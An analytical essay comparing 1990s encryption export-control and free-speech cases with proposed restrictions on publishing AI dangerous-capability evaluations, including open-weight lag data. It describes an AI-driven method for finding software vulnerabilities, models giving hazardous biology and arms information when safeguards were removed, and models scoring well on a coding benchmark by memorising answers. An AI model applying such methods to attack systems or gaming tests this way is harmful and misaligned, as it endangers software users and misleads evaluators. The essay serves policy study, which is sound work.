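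In *Defense Distributed*, the Third Circuit applied these ideas to guns. The company publishes files from which a 3D printer can make an untraceable plastic pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed gun makers. The company argued that all computer code is speech. The court disagreed in February 2026. It noted that robbing a bank would also be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, and that the First Amendment does not stop governments from banning ransomware. It concluded that the amendment does not protect purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. For other code, a court must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how they use it, what it is for, and what it conveys.

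The court did not apply this test to the gun files because the company had not explained what most of them were or how anyone used them, and had declined an invitation to add those details. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website, overstates the ruling by reporting that code is not protected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately reports that the decision gives technology companies a chance of protection if they can persuade a judge that their code is expressive.

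In April the Third Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked it for a response, a request that a single justice can make. The state has since filed a brief opposing review (Supreme Court, 2026).

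### Model weights and outputs

Under this test, model weights look more like object code than like Snuffle, because nobody reads the numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a lab that releases a small model for them to study is communicating with specialists, as the programmers in Corley were. A court might therefore protect that release but not the sale of the same file to a company that only wants to run it.

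Commentators disagree about what this means for AI regulation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The EFF, which supported Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption. It says the 1990s cases helped establish that "code is speech", which is fair as history, but later rulings protect code less than the slogan suggests. Even if a developer persuaded a court that its weights were speech, it could lose as Corley did if the government showed that the rule targeted what the model can do.

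Courts have said less about outputs. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, describes two further arguments. The first is that giving a foreigner a model's weights probably counts as an export under the Commerce Department's rules on deemed exports, but ordinary use probably does not, because a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights. The second, which the company Legion Legaltech has made in court, is that a model and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has placed beyond the President's emergency economic powers.

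### A licence for evaluation reports

If Congress required developers to get permission before publishing the results of dangerous capability evaluations, the rule would cover several kinds of material that the precedents treat very differently. The last column below is an inference from those precedents, none of which involved AI evaluations.

| Material | Nearest precedent | Protection from a licence rule |
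|---|---|---|
| The score, and the fact that a capability exists | Bernstein's paper, which even the State Department released | Strongest |
| Prompts and written elicitation methods | Bernstein's English instructions | Strong |
| Test programs in source code | *Bernstein* and *Junger* | Fairly strong if researchers read them |
| Attack code that people only run | *Corley* and *Defense Distributed* | Weak |
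| Model weights | *Defense Distributed* | Unsettled, probably weak |

In the 1990s the government's best argument was that it restricted encryption programs because of what they did, not what their authors said. It couldn't make that argument about a score. If a developer reports that its model solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks, nobody can run that sentence as a program. The government would want to stop it only because of what readers would learn, and courts apply a stricter test to content-based restrictions than the one in *Junger*.

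Prompts are more difficult, because the same English words can inform a reader and direct a machine. They are close to the spoken commands that Fletcher imagined in 1999. Someone who types a prompt into a model is commanding a computer, which the Second Circuit would not call speech, but someone who prints it in a report is telling other people how she tested the model. A court following *Defense Distributed* would ask who the prompt was for, so the report would have a good claim to protection even if someone later used the prompt for an attack. A written laboratory procedure is also instructions for people, and the government contrasted code with recipes and manuals when it defended the encryption rules.

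Better drafting could fix some of the faults the Bernstein court found in the encryption rules. Congress could set a 30-day deadline for licensing decisions, define the dangerous details narrowly and send disputes to a judge at once. These safeguards would answer the complaints about discretion and delay, but the government would still need a strong enough reason to refuse a license, because a truthful report on what an AI model can do is ordinary scientific speech. The censors in Freedman, by contrast, were looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect.

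A law that punishes people after publication would have a better chance in court. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, intending that they use it in a violent crime. A prosecutor has to prove that intention to a jury, and a publisher does not need permission first. Such a law would rarely reach a developer who published test results in good faith.

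### The *Progressive* case and the national-security exception

The government came closest to winning a national-security restraint in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who was not a physicist and had no access to secrets, worked from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design whatever its source.

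Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but feared it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He thought wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage its rights, while wrongly ruling against the government might end in nuclear war. He based his injunction on a specific law passed by Congress and on the enormous possible harm.

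The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, researchers found reports with sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of a government library, and Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before any appeals court had decided whether Warren was right. The magazine published Morland's article in November.

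Here, too, the restriction applied only to the one publisher the government had found, while other people worked out much the same thing from other sources. The lawsuit probably helped them by revealing that the article was essentially correct. A public fight to suppress an AI capability finding could likewise reveal that the finding is correct.

The comparison supports a licence only for the most extreme material. A tested procedure that brought a biological weapon within reach of a small group might meet the standard of direct and irreparable damage, or at least worry a judge as much as the bomb worried Warren, but a table of scores would not. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, and judges do not always accept the government's word on security. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that in August 2026, in a dispute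 between Anthropic and the Department of War, a federal judge wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. That case concerned retaliation, not publication, so it shows only that courts may ask for evidence.

### Secrecy by agreement

People can still promise to keep a secret. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he agreed in writing to publish nothing about its work without approval. In 1977 he published a book about the American withdrawal from Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court nevertheless made him surrender all his earnings from the book and submit future manuscripts for review.

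Staff at a government testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could be in a similar position if their terms of employment required it. The government can also classify findings that its own staff or contractors produce, and prosecute people with security clearances who leak them. It generally can't classify what a private company discovers with its own money, except in the nuclear field.

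Private agreements can restrict publication even further, because the First Amendment limits governments, not companies. A developer can leave a result out of its system card for any reason, and can require an outside tester to sign a confidentiality agreement before granting early access. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI firms to disclose information may even violate the firms' right not to speak, and California is an early test case. Most evaluation secrecy therefore needs no licensing system and would continue if a court struck one down.

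Secrecy agreements, like export controls, work poorly when people they don't cover can get the same information. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an order against another former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti, but refused to enforce his secrecy promise for material that was unclassified or that the government had officially disclosed. A promise also binds only the person who made it. A tester with early access to an unreleased model may have to stay silent for years, while a customer who runs the same test after release has agreed only to the terms of service. The developer can close the customer's account or sue him for breaking those terms, but the government would need one of the narrow exceptions to stop him from publishing.

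## The view that AI capability findings differ from ciphers

The futility, delay and free-speech arguments all depend on encryption being a fair guide to AI. Some writers doubt that it is, because a capability test reveals a different kind of knowledge from a cipher. Few people have made this argument in print about evaluation results. The closest arguments concern publishing AI research and exporting trained models, and anyone who holds this view has to extend them to scores, prompts and test questions.

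*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), an early statement of this view by two Oxford researchers, warned AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from another field, in this case computer security, not encryption. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied with arguments from old disputes about software flaws, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

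The students' argument repeats the futility argument about encryption in another setting, so the same reply applies. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether a given publication would help attackers more than defenders. An attacker gains little if he would have got the knowledge anyway, or if he cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe placed the attackers who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if a good defence exists and people can afford to adopt it. The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing would increase misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They set aside other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

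They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They wrote that researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is good advice if the whole field might follow it. Governments never agreed on a common rule for encryption. A few large AI developers can agree on one, but a developer that disagrees can keep publishing.

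### Weights and computing power

Anyone who typed in Bernstein's few pages of Snuffle and added a hash function could start encrypting. Reading that an AI model can break into a company's network does not give the reader that ability. The ability is in the model's weights, which the developer produced with a great deal of data and computing power.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and arms control, makes a similar distinction. The basic algorithms of machine learning are mostly open and so general that export rules would seldom cover them, but a trained model, or a data set selected and labelled for a weapon, can be specific enough to control. On this account, the failure of encryption controls predicts what happens to algorithms but not to trained models. Brockmann cautions, however, that officials rarely notice a transfer of files, and that a general-purpose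 model may be useful to an army without meeting the legal test for control.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how much the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks depends on the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found and Firefox's makers had fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and the researchers attributed the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

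But a finding is separate from the model, and the method behind this one was shorter than Snuffle. The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They had the model rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started separate copies on the most promising ones. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic published all of this. Anyone with a model of similar ability could use that description to find the same capability, and a competent tester might not need it.

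If these abilities come from general improvement, other developers will also reach them without reading Anthropic's report. Anthropic could still withhold the model, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar one, also for a small group of companies. The difference between a cipher and a model therefore protects the finding only until someone else has a comparable model.

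Another difference is that the encryption controls covered algorithms already in print, whereas a model can combine scattered facts into technical data that nobody has published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the legal exemptions for public information would not always cover such answers, partly because a reply to one user is not a publication. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. Every model produced information that would probably need an arms-export licence in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass safeguards.

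The institute did not say which categories it had tested, to avoid giving readers a roadmap. This protects little, because the arms list has only 21 categories and anyone with an account can ask about each one. The article accepts that the government should consider whether foreign models can do the same. It also differs from most commentary on the 1990s by listing cryptography among the technologies to which officials "successfully adapted" export controls. That description fits the rules of 2000 but not the 40-bit limit.

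### Who gains from the knowledge

Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. A bank that adopted a published cipher was immediately safer, and the harm to the public was indirect, through police and intelligence agencies losing access to some messages. Some AI capability findings, however, would mainly help people who want to do harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields to show why publication helps defenders more in some than in others. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so publication usually helps defenders once the software's maker has had some warning. When a researcher described in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, publication helped defenders much less, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Research on enriching uranium does not help anyone build bunkers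 that better withstand nuclear weapons.

They thought much AI misuse was closer to the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people recognising one another by voice. A biological finding could be worse. If a test produced a workable way of making a virus more dangerous, publishing it would help defenders only if they could develop a vaccine or treatment in time.

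Findings about software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more in the long run, as earlier automatic testing tools did, but they warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. When they wrote, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so publishing a complete list would have given criminals many flaws to exploit.

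The government made much the same argument about encryption, because it saw mainly the enemies and criminals who would use it. Officials who judge whether knowledge favours attackers may count the harms their own agency deals with and overlook the benefits to everyone else. The argument also applies to only part of what an evaluation produces. Software companies and health agencies can use a score as a warning, and it doesn't show an attacker how to do anything. A score may still encourage an attacker to try, which biosecurity specialists call an attention hazard. That is a reason to word reports carefully, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the danger of revealing an unrepaired flaw.

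Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some defenders are large technology companies, which could make the same discovery themselves and so gain little from reading about it. This weakens the case for publication when the defender is a company like Facebook, but smaller organisations with no AI researchers depend more on what others publish.

### Practical skill and the 2026 laboratory trial

Anyone who installed PGP could encrypt messages without understanding the mathematics. Someone following laboratory instructions still has to keep cells alive, choose the right chemicals and notice when something has gone wrong, and much of this is hard to learn from text.

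Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI models could make up for that lack of skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

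The study randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use only the ordinary internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

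| Completed all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The difference in the results could easily be due to chance, but the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful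 than any single model.

These figures contrast sharply with the models' results on written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had outscored human experts on most public multiple-choice biology tests and were close to full marks. A reader who saw only those scores would overestimate what a novice could do with these models.

The trial has serious limits as evidence about danger. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of the tasks, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and developers have since released stronger models. Hong and colleagues say that their results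 may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

If the result holds, it weakens the comparison with encryption, because people in another country can obtain a file without gaining the ability to do what it describes. A government could still obstruct a would-be attacker by controlling materials or watching laboratories. But the result also weakens the case for secrecy, since novices who failed with access to every leading model would probably not have succeeded with one more written procedure. The trial did not include the people to worry about, trained biologists who lack one piece of knowledge and so fall in the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

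The need for skill doesn't protect computer networks either. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack program by morning. That program would work for whoever ran it, as PGP did. In the 1990s, people needed skill to write good encryption software but not to use it. So the contrast is mainly between biology and software, whether the software is from the 1990s or today.

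### Keeping test questions out of training data

Test materials differ most clearly from ciphers, because testers have a reason to keep them private that is unrelated to attackers. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text. If that text includes a test and its answers, a model can score well from memory, and testers can no longer tell from the score what it can do.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Each problem describes a bug, and automatic tests check the model's repair. OpenAI had produced the set in 2024 and used coding scores in its safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit published in February, checked for memorisation in models from three companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce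 the original human repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini reproduced the repair, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

The audit also examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many tests rejected correct repairs for not using a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original code could supply that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve fairly. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised the field to invest in privately written tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

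Foreign availability does not matter when the secret is a set of test questions. If a laboratory in Paris writes its own hacking test, a private test in London still works, because the models have not seen the London questions. Test questions are more like a cryptographic key than a cipher, because a tester can publish the type of task and the scoring method while keeping the questions private. The comparison is imperfect, since a user can replace a stolen key instantly and for free, while experts may need months to write new questions.

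The drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot find its mistakes. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after auditing its 731 public tasks, the company estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It could do so because the tasks were public. A private test with the same faults might mislead its owner for years, and no one else could notice.

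Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find software flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them. This let them publish the method in detail without spoiling the test. But each flaw can serve as a new question only once, and the testers then have to keep it secret, as they would any other flaw, until someone has repaired the software.

### What developers and institutes withheld in 2025 and 2026

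The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that includes the largest developers, has set out a common approach to reporting biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about the tests by who should see it.

| Audience | Typical material |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, scores on public tests, limits of the study |
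| Trusted researchers, other developers, government agencies | Complete descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, ways of improving the model's performance |
| The developer, the tester and sometimes the government | Weaknesses in a specific model, special training data, private test questions |

The association's main reason for holding material back is that someone might learn from a report how to cause harm, or that the report might draw attention to a method. It also mentions trade secrets. The experts it consulted disagreed most about elicitation methods. Many wanted developers to publish them, but because there was too little agreement, the guidelines suggest giving the public only general information, such as how many hours testers spent on the work.

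The guidelines also say that what developers can publish may depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, developers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense for each report on its own, but a competitor who knows this practice could guess the result from how short the report is.

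Other documents give similar reasons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous capabilities as a common interest of rivals, but says that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full test transcripts may reveal information about particular pathogens, ways of improving a model's performance or weaknesses in its safeguards. It recommends that developers remove sensitive details that outside testers do not need.

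Government institutes have an extra reason to withhold findings, because they often depend on developers for early access to models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considered what the two countries' testing institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. Detailed methods would help other institutes run their own tests, but a leak could help criminals draw out the same abilities. Sharing results without a developer's consent, even after the model's release, could damage the relationship the testing depends on. The public may therefore see less than the institutes do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers had already given many details of their tests to selected outside bodies, including national institutes.

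Companies varied widely in how much detail they published. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that one developer had published seven pages of detailed hacking results, including figures for dozens of practice challenges. It found minimal details and no figures for Meta's Llama.

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found, because software makers had not yet repaired them. For some flaws, it printed a hash of the document describing the flaw, computed with the kind of one-way function that Snuffle used. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash. The hash shows that Anthropic already had the document,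 but readers have to wait for the release to find out whether the flaw was as serious as the company said.

Anthropic was less open in other respects. WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, noted on its blog that the company had not published full elicitation data for Mythos Preview and had blacked out parts of the risk report. Some outside testers also describe their findings only in general terms. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the OpenAI model, without some of its safeguards, occasionally gave hazardous information, such as analysis of which viral mutations might cause a pandemic. Developers restrict access to some models instead. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that only approved scientists, research institutes and government partners may use.

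Critics object that partial disclosure lets a developer choose the evidence. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares Anthropic's results to a highlight reel. Human experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model raised false alarms before its results were filtered. Other researchers had found that models good at spotting real bugs also reported nonexistent bugs in sound code. Anthropic had partly addressed this for memory-handling errors, which a checking tool can confirm, but gave no general false alarm rate. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that independent tests suggested the danger was real but more limited than the company had implied.

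Publishing a method helps attackers who have a comparable model, but it also lets independent researchers repeat the test and correct claims that are exaggerated or falsely reassuring. In the 1990s, outsiders who doubted the official account of foreign encryption could at least buy the products, but independent researchers cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released to them.

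Several proposals would keep the secrets but let others challenge the decision to withhold them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a public report must include for outsiders to judge a biology or chemistry test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. It cites a METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information without requiring their approval before publication. It also concedes that even under that arrangement, redactions can remove facts readers need to test a conclusion.

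*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for dangerous information can become a cover for "selective opacity". It proposes that a committee record who could misuse the material and how, then publish a log entry with the type of material, the names of the members who signed, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Outsiders could challenge a restriction that stayed in place past that date. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines suggest a time limit, perhaps 12 months, on restricting information about weaknesses in a specific model, but set none for elicitation methods.

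## How long an AI capability finding stays exclusive

How well the encryption precedent fits AI depends partly on how long others take to reach a capability after one developer finds it. A restriction is futile if they take a week, but may be quite useful if they take two years. The best evidence is the lag between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the open-weight models that later match them. A match by an open-weight model matters most because nobody can withdraw the model after its release.

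### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

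"Not significantly better" is a generous standard because an open model can count as level with a closed one that scored slightly higher. The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted an open model as level if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at 153.7. When the researchers required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

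*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the lag on the day a developer releases the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

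The lag measured when an open-weight model is released can be much shorter than the wait for a particular capability. Raschka put Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, 71 days behind a closed model. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that the 405B Llama was the first to do so. The two analyses used different tests, but both can be right, because Llama could match a 71-day-old closed model even if nobody had been able to download anything as good as GPT-4 for more than a year before Llama's release. Someone who wanted to keep a GPT-4 capability exclusive would have cared about the longer wait.

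### The lag on hacking tests

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking exercises. The exercises ranged in difficulty from those for technically minded novices to those for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

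AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which GPT-5.5 completed once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model on cyber tasks even when new. AISI's summary figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer of these tests and because a model may stall from losing track of a long task rather than from lacking hacking skill.

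AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened. AISI warned that the new figure covers only hacking skills and does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results from its own tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall. Later that year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 further behind on hacking than AISI and CAISI had put GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's summary *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built furniture.

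| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

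### Why the measured lag may be too short or too long

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI also found a wider gap on a private test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding set whose answers some models had memorised, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private test may also be harder, so memorisation need not explain the whole difference.

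The measurements also begin when a company releases a closed model, although the company may have found the capability months earlier in its own tests. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that developers may have stronger models they have not released. The lag is longer than the table shows if it is counted from the first finding.

AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they thought their results slightly underestimated those models. Someone with better prompts or tools might close part of the gap sooner. If so, publishing a good elicitation method could shorten the lag, at least for people who already have a fairly capable open-weight model.

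Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news article from late 2026, suggests that the lag for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to about nine months, from three to six. It cites tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia and American developers' efforts to make distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why Moonshot's model was weak at hacking. If these accounts are right, a government that wants a longer lag could do more by controlling chips and access to models than by keeping test results secret. But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had come within 64 days of the best closed models on Raschka's index.

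### Capabilities that others soon matched

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. So within weeks, another company was selling an ability that Anthropic had withheld.

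Moonshot, an open-weight developer, followed Anthropic by about three months. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks.

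Kimi K3 did much worse at another task. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked them to write attacks. The strongest models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they chose, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Two hacking findings that both matter to a government can therefore stop being exclusive at different times, which an average lag does not show.

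Private companies' tests in November suggest that open-weight models were catching up with closed models in some abilities. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's best hacking model, which only trusted partners could use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by A Security, an Israeli firm, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

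The firm had built the practice websites for the test, so no model could have memorised them. But the firm tested no Anthropic models, and finding planted flaws in a website is easier than taking over a browser. Both results show open-weight models doing well on particular tasks, not that they had caught up in general.

### How much delay a restriction can buy

Suppose other people reach a capability L months after the first developer discovers it, and a restriction on publishing it starts d months after the discovery. Without the restriction, outsiders could have the information from month d. If the restriction works perfectly, they get it in month L, when they find it themselves. The restriction therefore delays them by at most L − d months, and not at all if d is L or more. The table gives this maximum delay for the two ends of AISI's range.

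| Others need | Restriction starts after 1 month | Restriction starts after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

Each month a government waits to restrict a finding shortens the possible delay by a month, which is a larger share of the delay when the lag is short. A government that waits three months instead of one loses a third of the possible delay if others need seven months to catch up, and two-thirds if they need four. With the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a restriction that started after one month could gain about five weeks, and one that started after three months would be too late.

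These are upper limits, because someone may leak the information or find it sooner than the average. Another closed developer may also get there first. If OpenAI matches Anthropic within a month, a restriction that starts after that month and binds only Anthropic does not delay OpenAI's customers. A government can bind two American companies more easily than it can bind Moonshot, so it may still have time to restrict both before an open-weight model catches up.

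A developer has more time to restrict a finding if it acts before releasing the model. If Anthropic finds a capability two months before release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, L, the time the finding stays exclusive, is six months. A restriction that starts on the day of the finding could cover all six. This favours letting the developer decide, since officials who first learn of a finding from a published report have already lost those two months.

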